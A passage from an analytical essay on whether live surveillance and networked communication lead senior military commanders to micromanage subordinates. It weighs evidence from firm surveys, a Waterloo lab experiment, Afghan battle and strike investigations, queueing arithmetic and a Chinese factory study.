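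The study used intranets, meaning leased lines or similar private links between a firm's sites, as its measure of easier communication. Its measure of easier access to information was enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks, production and staff in one system. For the shop floor, it used software that helps workers design and make parts.

Plant managers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, by 0.19 of a standard deviation, and more autonomy in firms with ERP, by the same amount. Both results were statistically significant at the 5 percent level after controlling for country, industry, size and workforce education. The effects are modest, since a drop of that size would move a typical plant manager from the middle of the autonomy ranking to roughly the 43rd percentile. Bloom and colleagues considered them substantial, calculating that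 a 60 percent rise in intranet use would reduce autonomy by as much as a 38 percent cut in the share of employees with degrees. But that cut would lower autonomy by only 0.04 of a standard deviation.

The findings were weaker for workers than for plant managers. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers, as the model predicts. Intranets were associated with less, by about four percentage points, but this result was not statistically significant in the main analysis. A plant manager sits somewhere near the level of a brigade commander, with headquarters above and several layers below. The evidence is therefore better for that level than for captains and squad leaders, whose autonomy is the concern of critics of up-creep.

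A firm might also install an intranet because headquarters already runs everything. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunication prices, which no single manufacturer controls. Leased lines cost far more in some countries than in others, partly because former state monopolies kept their power over prices. Countries differ in many other ways too, so the study compared industries within each country. If cheap communication centralizes firms, plant managers should keep more autonomy where lines are expensive, especially in the industries that rely most on intranets.

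In those industries, firms were less likely to have intranets and their plant managers had more autonomy in countries where lines were expensive, such as Poland, than in countries where they were cheap, such as Sweden. The estimated effect of intranets was −2.8 standard deviations, about fifteen times the estimate from the simple comparison, and significant only at the 10 percent level. An effect that big is hard to believe, so the price evidence supports the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size. Bloom and colleagues also conceded that their price measure predicted intranet use less strongly than they would have liked.

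The two technologies' opposite relationships with plant managers' autonomy are harder to dismiss. Both technologies should have increased autonomy if networks mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with one another, and both should have reduced it if networks mattered mainly because they told headquarters more about the plants. The ERP result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that leaders intervene simply because they can see. Plant managers in firms with ERP had more freedom, even though ERP gives headquarters a live view of production, orders and stocks, and IT managers in a separate survey thought it informed top and middle managers about equally well.

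### How far factories resemble armies

The trade-off between knowing and asking applies to both armies and manufacturers, because in both the people at the top have the least time. But in Garicano's model, the manager knows everything the worker knows and more. A general may know more about tactics than a captain and still not know that the wall in front of the captain has a gap. When superiors lack this kind of local, short-lived knowledge, the captain has to describe the situation before anyone can give her a useful answer, and the model includes only the time the manager spends answering.

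Military decisions also differ from those in the survey, which covered investment, hiring, products and marketing. A plant manager can usually wait a day for headquarters to answer on such matters, but a captain under fire can't, and even an easy call may make her miss an opportunity. The model also has workers decide when to ask questions, whereas critics of up-creep complain mainly about generals who intervene without being asked.

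Communicating also exposes armies to a danger that factories don't face. Radio and network traffic are the main reason enemies can find and target command posts, according to CEPA, a think tank, which expects officers who can't stop directing by radio to be wiped out. Against an enemy with good direction-finding equipment and artillery, anyone who sends a question risks being shelled. Under Garicano's model, that risk is a reason to train captains to decide alone. Easy communication encourages generals to intervene, but it is easy partly because they have fought enemies who couldn't listen in.

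Trucking may be a closer comparison than manufacturing. Bloom and colleagues discuss earlier research by the economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard on onboard computers, which let trucking companies check how carefully their drivers drove. Companies that could monitor driving gave drivers less independence. Technology that measures results more accurately should instead encourage delegation, because a boss who can reward good results has less need to control the work. This might explain why ERP didn't centralize factories, since much of its data concerns orders, stocks and output. Drone video is more like the onboard computer, because it shows a general how a captain is doing her job while she does it.

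Business also offers some weaker evidence. Nextgov cites a Harvard Business School study that found chief executives more involved in day-to-day affairs in 2006 than in 1986. Computers arrived in offices during roughly the same period, but many other things changed too. Bloom and colleagues found no clear link between autonomy and the number of computers per employee. They had expected this because a computer makes it easier both to ask for answers and to find them oneself.

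### The Waterloo experiment

Unlike the evidence above, *Examining the Impact of Increasing Location-Based Information Fidelity on Command Center Decision-Making* (Cerar, 2011), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, directly tested whether commanders interfere more when they can see their subordinates. Cerar worked with the local branch of REACT, a volunteer team that helps with first aid, traffic and crowds at parades and other public events. Its commanders sat in a trailer with radios and had no live map. They insisted that volunteers should make their own decisions, and in recordings from two parades they mostly exchanged information with the volunteers and gave few orders.

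Cerar then had 20 graduate students each play the commander at an imaginary fireworks display in a laboratory. Each student ran two similar 20-minute sessions, coordinating seven field agents by radio through incidents such as a suspected stroke or a girl with a fishhook in her neck. A researcher played all seven agents from a script. Students had a paper map and a written plan in both sessions, and in one they also had a large screen showing where every agent was. Half the students used the screen in their first session and half in their second.

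In each session some agents left their assigned positions without telling the commander. One, for example, went to help with a small crowd problem and then returned. With the live map, 16 of the 20 students spoke up about the first such departure and 12 about the second. Without it, students couldn't see the departures, and nobody reacted to either. The contrast shows that most people who noticed a harmless departure said something about it, not that the map made anyone more controlling by temperament.

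Cerar counts these reactions as micromanagement, an interpretation that favors the hypothesis. One student described asking agents who moved what they were doing, which is questioning rather than directing. Cerar also coded every radio message by type and found no increase in commands, which averaged 12.35 per session without the map and 11.65 with it, a difference easily due to chance (*p* = .536). No other message type changed significantly either.

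The students' feelings changed more than their orders. After each session they reported, on a seven-point scale, whether they had felt "some desire to correct the actions of the field agents." Four agreed after the session without the map, and 11 after the session with it (*p* = .014). Several said they had held back. "I guess I didn't want to be a jerk," one explained. This question was one of seven, however, and the difference would not be significant under a strict correction for that many questions (a threshold of about .007).

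The students' greater confidence in their own decisions would still be significant after the correction (*p* = .005), as would their stronger sense of knowing what was going on outside (*p* = .001). This fits the idea that a live picture raises confidence. But Cerar didn't score whether the students' decisions were right, so the experiment can't show whether they became overconfident, like the colonel, or had good reason to feel surer.

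The interviews suggest that watching could also lead to intervention by reducing trust. Students who saw agents wandering from their posts trusted them less, and those who used the map first still distrusted them in the second session, when they could no longer see them. Before using the map, some students hadn't considered that agents might not be where the plan put them. A colonel who correctly estimated his own accuracy at 75 percent would still take over if the video made him lower his estimate of the captain's from 80 percent to 70. Seeing a few sensible departures from the plan would be enough to cause this if he didn't know the reasons for them.

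Boredom may also contribute. REACT's commanders had long stretches with nothing to do, and one student liked the map because it "gave me something interesting to watch." An idle commander with a live screen will probably notice more small irregularities than a busy one.

The students in the laboratory wanted to correct people even without some of the pressures on real generals, such as the prospect of an inquiry or a career spent in combat. Real commanders might feel this desire more strongly because they are accountable, or less strongly because they know and trust their people, while the students had only just met theirs over the radio.

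Cerar tried to check the findings with REACT on a very small scale. One experienced volunteer went through the laboratory sessions and gave more orders with the map than without it (15 against 12), but asked for information slightly less often. By contrast, at a real Canada Day event where the team used the map, the commander asked for information 42 times, compared with 15 before the map arrived, while orders hardly changed. Cerar treats this event in one chapter of the thesis as preliminary evidence of more micromanagement, but states in another that it didn't show the trend.

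SurfNet's project page, *Impact of Increasing Situation Awareness Information Fidelity on Command Decision Making*, states only that an increase in micromanagement "may occur." There seems to be no published replication. Van de Walle (2016) ran a controlled experiment on emergency response teams, varying whether they received summaries and whether a central coordinator distributed their information. The experiment measured the teams' awareness of the situation, but not how often anyone interfered. A proper replication would use trained officers with subordinates they knew and score each intervention as right or wrong.

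## What distant leaders misread and how much they can process

A leader who intervenes from a distance may misread what is on his screen, or he may read it correctly but face more decisions than he can make in time. Better cameras could reduce his misreadings and still make him slower, because they would give him more to decide.

### The battle on the screen

In March 2002, during Operation Anaconda, US troops attacked al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley. Predator drones filmed the fighting, and leaders in Washington watched it live. They had never before had a continuous view of Americans in ground combat, according to a newspaper story quoted in Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home*. Soldiers in the battle told the same reporter that the video gave them little useful information. Singer quotes Major Louis Bello, the fire-support coordinator of the 10th Mountain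 Division, who said the video tended to "seduce" commanders into concentrating on what the drone was filming, when something more important was often happening elsewhere.

Sensors missed much of what was happening elsewhere. Before the battle, US forces pointed every available surveillance system at an area about ten kilometers square, but they found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that troops later identified there. Some fighters hid under overhanging rock, and small groups in robes looked like herdsmen from a distance. Most of the fire on American troops came from positions nobody had spotted.

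Commanders also misread what did appear on the screen. They mistook al-Qaeda fighters on a mountain for Americans because the original plan called for Americans to be there.

*Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) reconstructs one night of the operation. Milani, an Army colonel, interviewed most of the participants, studied the video and forensic evidence, and climbed the mountain where they fought. Early on March 4, a helicopter tried to land a reconnaissance team on a peak called Takur Ghar. Al-Qaeda gunners hit the helicopter, and a Navy SEAL named Neal Roberts fell out. The officer who controlled the reconnaissance teams was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain, with working radios and a liaison officer at division headquarters. He soon had a plan to rescue Roberts. But the commander of the special operations task force took control away from him and gave it to a staff in Oman,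 more than a thousand miles away. That staff could also call on supporting forces, but Milani found that it was given control mainly because it had access to Predator video.

This is a clearer case of up-creep than most that critics cite, because the commander, the officer he bypassed and the reason are all on record. Some of the harm came from poor communications rather than from the quality of the picture. The staff in Oman depended on satellite radios, which were unreliable and crowded with traffic. It told a relief force of Rangers to land away from the peak, but the helicopter crews misunderstood the instruction or never received it. The leading helicopter flew to the spot where al-Qaeda had already hit two others, and a rocket-propelled grenade brought it down. Five of the seven Americans killed in the battle were aboard it.

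Milani believes that the officer near the mountain would have insisted on a safer landing zone and could have told the crews so over a more reliable radio. Nobody can be certain of that, but the task force commander later concluded that it would probably have been better to leave the rescue to that officer.

The picture was also poor. At night the Predator recorded heat rather than visible light, from more than a mile above the peak, and the satellite link degraded the image further. Milani compares the result to 20/200 eyesight, meaning a viewer could see at 20 feet only what a person with normal sight can see at 200. People who saw the same footage described it differently. General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the US ground forces, suggested that he had seen three fighters capture Roberts and execute him. Others saw Roberts attack a bunker with his pistol.

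Analysts replayed the tapes for almost two weeks and concluded that Roberts had attacked the bunker, an account a senior officer then gave at his memorial service. But the physical evidence showed that Roberts had been dead for some time before the attack, and his pistol was still as he had carried it before the mission. The man in the video was an al-Qaeda fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's rucksack, but Milani wrote that Roberts's colleagues "saw what they needed to see."

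These analysts made such mistakes without the pressure of battle, when they had plenty of time and could stop the tape. The Predator had recorded the whole attack on the bunker, which lasted about 15 minutes. A year later, with autopsies and witness statements, Milani still couldn't tell who inside the bunker had shot the attacker. It may have been other al-Qaeda fighters who mistook the attacker for an American, or an American whose team had left him for dead.

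### Units that looked idle

A map can mislead even if every symbol on it is correct. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks, the overall commander, followed the advance on Blue Force Tracker, a large electronic display of US units and the Iraqi units facing them. In a story Singer retells from *Cobra II*, Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's history of the invasion, Franks saw several Army units with no Iraqi units near them, concluded that they were neither moving nor fighting, and furiously rebuked his land forces commander.

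Those units were in one of the toughest battles of the invasion, against Saddam Fedayeen, irregular fighters in teams too small to get their own symbols on a map of that scale. Singer's account is second-hand and hedged with "reportedly," but the mistake it describes is easy to make. A commander who forgets that a map's scale limits which enemies appear on it will mistake an empty area for a safe one. Franks could have learned about the fighting by asking what the units were doing before he complained that they were idle.

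Symbols for friendly units leave out much too. Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military thought, wrote in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute that a blue icon can show a commander where a company is. It doesn't necessarily show whether the company's leader has slept in the past 48 hours, whether two of its platoons have lost their most experienced sergeants, or whether the soldiers trust their newly arrived replacements. Two companies with identical icons may therefore differ greatly in what they can do next.

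McDermott takes much of his argument from Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer who left general headquarters in 1915 to command a regiment. Svechin found that the troops looked nothing like the army his former colleagues imagined, and he spent a lot of time among his companies to learn their condition. Once, a higher headquarters ordered him to stay forward and protect a neighboring corps. By the time the order arrived, the situation had changed and he had been withdrawing for hours, but division headquarters still reprimanded him.

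Svechin's superiors had paper maps and field telephones, so this kind of ignorance predates networks. McDermott thinks networks can make it more dangerous by giving senior commanders an "illusion of control." That is plausible, though he supports it with examples and doesn't measure how often it happens. A headquarters could close some of the gap by asking its companies to report how much their leaders have slept and how many sergeants they have lost, but that would mean more reports for tired people to write and busy people to read.

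### Hours of watching

On February 21, 2010, coalition aircraft attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12. A US Special Forces commander on the ground had believed that the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank him. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he let the situation develop for several hours but never clearly understood who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going.

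Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, put much of the blame on the Predator crew watching the convoy from Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The crew ignored or played down information that the convoy might not be an attacking force, and McHale called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional."

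Uruzgan is good evidence that people watching from a distance can mislead themselves and others. But no general took the decision away from the commander on the ground, so it is weak evidence of up-creep. If anything, his superiors did too little. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan also faulted the command posts above him for failing to analyze the situation properly or give him the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level. If someone at brigade had asked the drone crew how it knew the passengers were fighters, that would have been the kind of oversight Lamb defends.

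Eleven years later, a longer period of surveillance also ended in civilian deaths. On August 29, 2021, a US strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found that the people involved had sincerely judged a vehicle to be an imminent threat to American forces at the city's airport, based mainly on intelligence and the vehicle's movements over eight hours. Three days before the strike, an attack had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another.

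The investigators found no violation of the law. They attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes. This bias helps explain why eight hours of observation did not correct the mistake. An ordinary driver makes stops, meets people and loads things into his car in that time, and an observer who expects a bomb can find each of these suspicious. More video helps only if the observer is willing to treat some of it as evidence against his theory. The investigators recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias before a strike.

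These cases cannot show how often distant observers make mistakes. Investigators examine strikes that kill the wrong people, while a strike that a commander calls off because he sees children on the screen rarely leads to a public report. Inquiries can reveal how video misleads, but an estimate of its overall effect would also have to include the mistakes it prevented.

### When the people on the scene are wrong

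People close to the fighting also misread it, as several did at Takur Ghar. The crew of one gunship, an aircraft with heavy guns and night-vision sensors, didn't detect the al-Qaeda fighters on the peak, although there were footpaths in the snow. After the damaged helicopter came down, the leader of the reconnaissance team radioed that his men would make a quick climb back up to Roberts. He didn't realize they were more than seven kilometers away from Roberts and 3,000 feet below him. The crew of another gunship could see an infrared strobe light on the peak with eight to ten people around it. They had heard the team leader's message and thought some of those people might be Americans, so they didn't fire. According to Milani, Roberts had probably switched on the light himself, and the people around it were the enemy.

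A wider view can correct such errors. On October 3, 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the crew and the Special Forces commander on the ground had both mistaken it for a Taliban-controlled building about 400 meters away. The military's "No Strike List" contained the hospital's correct location, but the crew did not have ready access to the list.

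The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff were telling US officials that their hospital was under attack. The warning had to pass through several levels of command, and the commander on the ground did not understand what was happening and stop the strike until about 2:38. At least 30 people died, and MSF later put the number at 42.

The people at the center of this fight were wrong, and people outside it could have corrected them without a distant headquarters taking over the battle. The crew needed one fact, which the military already had in a database and the charity was repeating by telephone. The warning took 19 minutes to get through. A faster connection between the officials who took those calls and the aircraft could have cut most of that delay and perhaps saved some lives. Critics who want less communication between headquarters and the front need to account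 for cases like this.

Kunduz also fits the stricter version of Lamb's test, which requires a superior to be able to say what he knows that his subordinate doesn't. An official who had the hospital's coordinates could have met that requirement, but the task force commander at Takur Ghar would have struggled to, because his staff had a blurred picture of a mountain that his subordinate could see for himself.

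### More reports, no faster decisions

Even accurate information helps only if someone has time to use it. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and several partner institutions tested this in two experiments, published in 2016. In one, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory played a computer game in which they captured hidden targets on a 14-by-14 grid map. A new target appeared every 15 seconds. Players read text reports of its location and sent one or more of their four units to catch it.

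Each report had a 50 percent chance of being correct, and an incorrect one was off by a single square. Players could locate targets more accurately by combining reports. If one report placed a target at C7 and another placed it at C9, the target had to be at C8. In different rounds the players received one, five or nine reports per target.

The extra reports didn't help the players. They took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .62). But the reports did contain useful information. When the researchers gave the same reports to a program that combined them perfectly, it captured targets much faster with five than with one, though going from five to nine helped less.

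This result does not show that extra information does harm. The experiment had only 24 players, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction. The reports also came quickly, as many as nine in about 16 seconds. The researchers expected that people doing a simple task without time pressure might keep improving as they received more information. A general planning next month's campaign is closer to that situation than one following a firefight.

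In the other experiment, 28 pairs of university volunteers played a version of the game in which one player read the reports and marked likely targets on the map, and the other sent units to capture them. In half the pairs, each player saw only the information his or her role required, while in the other half, both players saw everything.

Sharing everything made no significant difference to speed, but it lowered players' ratings of their own situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Players rated themselves after each round on a four-point scale. Those with shared information averaged 3.04 and those with restricted information 3.32 (*p* = .006). Players with shared information also trusted their partners less, at 3.42 against 3.76 (*p* = .02). The researchers suggest that people who can see their partner's material start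 to second-guess the partner's decisions. Because the awareness scores are self-ratings, the lower scores may reflect lower confidence rather than a worse grasp of the game.

The Waterloo experiment with volunteer coordinators also found that people trusted others less once they could watch them. Cerar's students felt they knew more about events outside when they had a live map, whereas the players with shared information felt they knew less. The kind of information may explain this difference, since people can take in a map of seven agents at a glance but have to read a second stream of text.

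Some players with shared information may have tried to do their partner's job. They could read the raw reports and send out a unit before the partner had marked anything. On average, players with shared information didn't act significantly sooner than those with restricted information. But pairs took longer to capture targets in rounds where the time between the partners' actions varied widely from one target to the next. The researchers think taking over worked for some targets but overloaded the player on many others. A slow or erratic partner could also have caused both the uneven timing and the slower captures, so the correlation doesn't establish whether taking over slowed the captures.

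The experiment also varied what players were told about the reliability of their two sources of reports. One source was right 90 percent of the time and the other only 10 percent. In some rounds the screen labeled them correctly, in some it swapped the labels, and in some it gave no labels. Captures took 11.2 seconds on average with correct labels, 13.2 with none and 17.0 with swapped ones. In this game, swapped labels slowed players significantly compared with correct labels or none, but correct labels were not significantly better than none. A commander who ranks a video feed above an officer who can see the mountain may likewise be trusting the less reliable source.

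### A line outside the general's door

A leader can also run short of time when every decision is simple and every report is correct. Suppose a general insists on approving every strike in his area. Each decision takes him ten minutes on average, so he can settle six an hour. Requests arrive at random. The average time from request to answer, in hours, is then

1 ÷ (6 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | How much of the time he is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of requests in hand |
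|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 5 |
| 5½ | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| More than 6 | 100% | Grows without end | Grows without end |

Going from five requests an hour to five and a half adds a tenth to his work but doubles the wait, because requests arrive unevenly. He can't save idle minutes from a lull for the next rush, and the busier he is overall, the fewer lulls he has in which to catch up.

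The formula assumes that decision times vary randomly too, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every decision took exactly ten minutes, the average wait for an answer at five and a half requests an hour would be about 65 minutes instead of two hours. Battles probably lengthen the wait, because one enemy attack can set off a dozen requests at once. A sensible staff would also handle urgent requests first, which speeds up those answers and delays the rest.

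Now suppose the general delegates the decisions to six deputies, each responsible for part of the area. They are less experienced and take 15 minutes per decision, 50% longer than the general. If they share the five and a half requests an hour equally, the average time to an answer is about 20 minutes, a sixth of the time it took when the general decided everything. Answers come sooner because each deputy is busy less than a quarter of the time and can usually start on a new request immediately.

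The general may make better decisions than his deputies, but a better decision is useless if it comes too late. If each chance to strike lasts half an hour, the general would answer only 22 percent of requests in time, and the deputies 79 percent. If he is right 95 percent of the time and they are right 70 percent, he would answer 21 percent of requests both correctly and in time, and they would answer 55 percent. If the requests could safely wait until evening, he would do better than the deputies because he is right more often. He could also keep one difficult request an hour, which he would answer in 12 minutes on average, and leave the rest to his deputies.

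New equipment can lengthen the line of requests waiting for a general even if it helps him decide faster. Suppose a better display cuts his time per decision from ten minutes to eight, so he can settle 7.5 requests an hour. If requests stay at three an hour, the average time to an answer drops from 20 minutes to about 13. But in Garicano's model, subordinates refer more problems upward when answers become easier to get. If requests rise to seven an hour, the average time to an answer rises to two hours.

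### Why an overloaded leader keeps deciding

The general in this example could shorten the line of requests by delegating most of his decisions, but he may not do it. He can settle any given request in 10 minutes, while a deputy would take 15 and, he thinks, be more likely to get it wrong. Live video may make him surer of that than he should be. When he considers the requests one at a time, each seems like one he should handle himself.

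This reasoning leaves out the delay to other requests. When five and a half requests arrive an hour, one more adds about 24 hours of waiting in total. Two of those hours are the wait for its own answer. The other 22 are spread over the requests behind it, because the line can take about a day to clear at that rate, and every request that joins in the meantime waits a little longer. At three requests an hour, one more delays the others by only 20 minutes in total. A real battle would usually slacken before a full day had passed, so 24 hours is an upper figure, but the added delay still rises steeply as the line fills.

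The general doesn't notice this delay. He spends ten minutes on each decision and feels he is working hard and deciding quickly. The officers who lose two hours waiting are somewhere else, and if a target drives away in the meantime, he can easily blame bad luck. He would have to measure how long requests wait, as well as how long he spends on them, to find out that he is the cause.

Delegating also takes time at the start, because the leader would have to tell six deputies what risks he accepts, which targets are sensitive and when to call him. At five and a half requests an hour, he has only about five free minutes in each hour, so he has little time to brief them when he most needs their help. Once he is overwhelmed, handling the next request himself will always look quicker than explaining to someone else how to do it. This is a reason to settle the limits of everyone's authority before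 a battle, as mission command requires.

He may also respond to overload by reading less. One Air Force officer who planned strikes in the Middle East told Singer that he received a three-inch-thick folder of intelligence every morning and had time only to glance through it before giving crews their tasks for the day. A lot of data, in his words, was "falling on the floor." Skimming avoids delay, but it gives up some of the information advantage that was supposed to justify making decisions at headquarters.

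### Overload below

Delegation relieves a general only if his subordinates have time to decide, and networks can take up their time too. During the battle in Anaconda, officers on higher staffs telephoned Hagenbeck's staff to ask for information and make suggestions. Some wanted details for their own generals' morning briefings. Singer relates that Hagenbeck told a reporter this was "disruptive." A question that seems small to a distant officer with a live feed can interrupt people who are already fighting, and a dozen other officers with the same feed may have questions too.

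Major Wayne Culbreth, an Army officer who develops AI tools for tactical commanders, argues in a separate Modern War Institute article that the worst overload now falls on company commanders. The US Army is testing a system called Next Generation Command and Control, which connects data on intelligence, artillery, movement, supplies and airspace across a division. A brigade commander has a staff of about 150 to interpret this data on large displays in a protected operations center. A company commander may see essentially the same map and video on a single tablet in a basement under artillery fire. Of the three people he has to help him, his second-in-command is probably organizing supplies, his first sergeant is moving casualties and the third is operating the radio.

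That captain may have to follow video from his own small drones, satellite and electronic-warfare reports, artillery and airspace tools, chat rooms shared with neighboring units, and new orders from battalion and brigade. Culbreth gives the example of a system that cuts the time between spotting a target and firing at it from 10 minutes to 30 seconds. If the captain has to watch six chat streams and three video feeds to use it safely, the company may end up slower overall.

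The Army's tests have so far provided more evidence about levels of command with staffs than about those without. In one test, soldiers in a division's artillery received new software on a Sunday night, trained on it on Monday and used it for live operations that afternoon. Culbreth points out that this was a brigade-sized organization with fire direction centers, targeting officers and intelligence sections, whose whole job is to process such data. Its success is weak evidence of how well a captain with a tablet but no staff would manage.

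Culbreth cites the Ukrainian defenders of Pokrovsk in late 2025 as evidence from combat. He writes that they could see Russian troops infiltrating the city block by block but lacked the infantry and the "command bandwidth" to respond in time. The shortage of infantry makes this a weak test of his argument, because a commander with no troops to send can't stop infiltrators, however clearly he thinks. Culbreth doesn't measure how many decisions company commanders face per hour or how well they make them. He wants the Army to collect these data and to make the mental load on company commanders a performance standard for new systems, alongside speed and reliability. He also wants software, including AI, to filter out information that doesn't bear on the company's mission.

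The six deputies in the example answered requests faster than the general because they had time to spare. If feeds, chat messages and questions from above tripled the time each deputy needed per request, from 15 minutes to 45, the average time to an answer would rise from about 20 minutes to nearly two and a half hours. That is longer than requests waited when the general decided them all himself.

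## What subordinates lose when they are watched and directed

A general who watches a raid without sending a message may still change it, because the people on the ground know he is watching. "The Clarity Fallacy," a Modern War Institute article by Sergeant First Class Jerae Perez, an American soldier with more than 14 years' service, describes this effect. A squad leader has a clear task, a known route and the authority to go, but he radios headquarters for confirmation anyway and waits. Headquarters tells him to execute, and he starts the same plan later than he could have.

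Perez thinks the squad leader is behaving rationally when he asks for confirmation. His decision might go wrong, and it might also look wrong to his superiors. He used to face these risks at different times, because his superiors judged him after he acted. With a live feed he faces both at once, and asking for confirmation protects him from looking wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subordinate is 90 percent sure of a target that has a one-in-five chance of escaping while he waits for an answer. If he acts immediately, he has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake for which he alone is responsible. If he asks first and his superior simply agrees, the chance of success falls from 90 percent to 72. But his superior then shares responsibility for any mistake, and few people will investigate a target's escape. So he may ask even when nobody has ordered him to, which makes the mission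 less likely to succeed.

Perez uses the squad leader as an illustration and doesn't count how often soldiers hesitate like this. Soldiers sometimes have good reasons to check, such as when friendly troops may have moved. Unlike the officers whose "Mother, may I?" complaints Singer reported, this squad leader already has permission, so delegating authority to him would not be enough. Perez wants commanders to say in advance which decisions they expect subordinates to make without checking. He also wants them to turn off the feeds during some training to see how tempo and initiative change, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

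### Curtains on the factory floor

The best measurements of how people behave under observation come from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), a study of a factory in southern China where 14,000 people made mobile phones and similar devices. Managers could see across floors several football fields long and tell each worker's job and rank by hat color.

Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers, without telling their coworkers who they were. The coworkers soon taught them faster ways to work and told them to stop using these methods whenever a manager came near. One student estimated that a shortcut for applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from the shortcuts. They hid the shortcuts because explaining a better method to managers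 took too much effort and using it openly could get them into trouble. Bernstein saw output drop when managers actively supervised a line.

He then ran an experiment on 16 lines that made USB data cards, each with a day crew and a night crew. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but one worker remarked that they could be much more productive behind curtains, and he tried that instead. He put curtains around two randomly chosen lines, which hid four crews, and compared those crews with the other 28 for five months.

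The curtained crews went from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the others fell from 219 to 218, a relative gain of about 25 units, or 11.5 percent. Bernstein describes the improvement as up to 10 to 15 percent, but when his models allow for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimated gain is 14.5 to 16.7 units, about 7 or 8 percent. The gain is statistically significant either way. But only two lines had curtains, so some peculiarity of those lines could account for part of it.

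People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in an experiment, which could explain the gain on the curtained lines. But output there rose more at night (from 212 to 247) than by day, even though the night crews believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but it is not conclusive, because the crews swapped shifts roughly every month.

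Behind the curtains, workers moved between stations to clear bottlenecks, and the students counted 16 new ideas being tried in the first week. Before the curtains went up, workers on one line had waited two hours for the right engineer to authorize a fix. On one of the curtained lines, a junior supervisor had workers copy down the English error messages from their computers, got an engineering manager to help translate them, and posted the translations beside the screens. Workers could then solve many of the problems themselves. Workers behind the curtains also wasted less time keeping lookout and pretending to follow the official method.

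Managers could still follow each line's output by computer, because the curtain hid only how the workers produced it. An army could partly copy this division by having a brigade commander track which companies have reached their objectives and leave the squads' video to the captains.

But these workers repeated the same task about 2,400 times a shift and knew it better than their managers did, while a new lieutenant may not know his job better than his commanders do. His mistakes could also kill people, not just spoil data cards. Unlike Perez's squad leader, the workers hid what they did instead of asking about it, but both were trying to show their superiors what they thought the superiors wanted to see.

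Observation can also improve work. Bernstein cites a study by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers sped up when in sight of faster colleagues. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes field and laboratory experiments in food service in which quality and efficiency improved when customers and staff could see each other. *Making Transparency Transparent*, a later review by Bernstein, lists several other studies in which monitoring motivated people. A general with a drone feed is probably more like the factory managers than like the cashiers' colleagues or the restaurants' customers, who had little power to punish anyone for departing from a procedure. Bernstein could not test whether output would fall again without the curtains, because the factory's busy season prevented him from removing them and most of the lines then closed.

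### Officers who never get to decide

Subordinates may also lose practice at making decisions. Colonel Mark Boone complained in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021) that after nearly two decades of fighting insurgents in the Middle East, colonels were making decisions that captains should have made. He thought this stifled subordinates' development, left them resentful and dependent, and bred distrust. Players with shared information in Marusich's experiments also reported distrust.

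Officers learn to judge risk partly by making decisions and living with the results. A captain who spends three years relaying a colonel's decisions may become a colonel without having made many hard ones himself, and he may then know no other way to supervise captains than to decide for them.

The loss of practice could eventually make the takeover look justified. Suppose the overconfident colonel in the earlier example directed his captains for years, and the lost practice cut their success rate from 80 percent to 70. His own 75 percent would then be better than theirs, but the army would still be worse off than when it left the captains alone.

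Boone doesn't measure any such decline. He blames both technology and the strict rules of counterinsurgency, under which armies gave the authority to strike to higher commanders to avoid killing civilians. They might have done much of this without video. A colonel can also use recorded video to teach a captain by reviewing it with him after the operation. To measure the loss of experience, an army would have to compare how officers from closely and loosely supervised units make decisions when nobody is available to help them.

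### How Russian troops lost Starlink

Russian commanders in Ukraine lost much of their view of their own troops within a few days in February 2026. They had relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which didn't sell it in Russia. Russian forces had gotten terminals through other countries and registered them under false names.

The Insider's *No connection* describes how these terminals sent drone video to headquarters, helped gunners correct their fire, and let commanders direct small assault groups. David Axe writes for CEPA that newly mobilized soldiers often didn't know the ground, so they connected a camera to a terminal and streamed the view ahead of them. One team strapped its camera and terminal to a horse. A distant commander used the video to steer the soldiers across no-man's-land one kilometer at a time, and few of Singer's generals were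 this involved.

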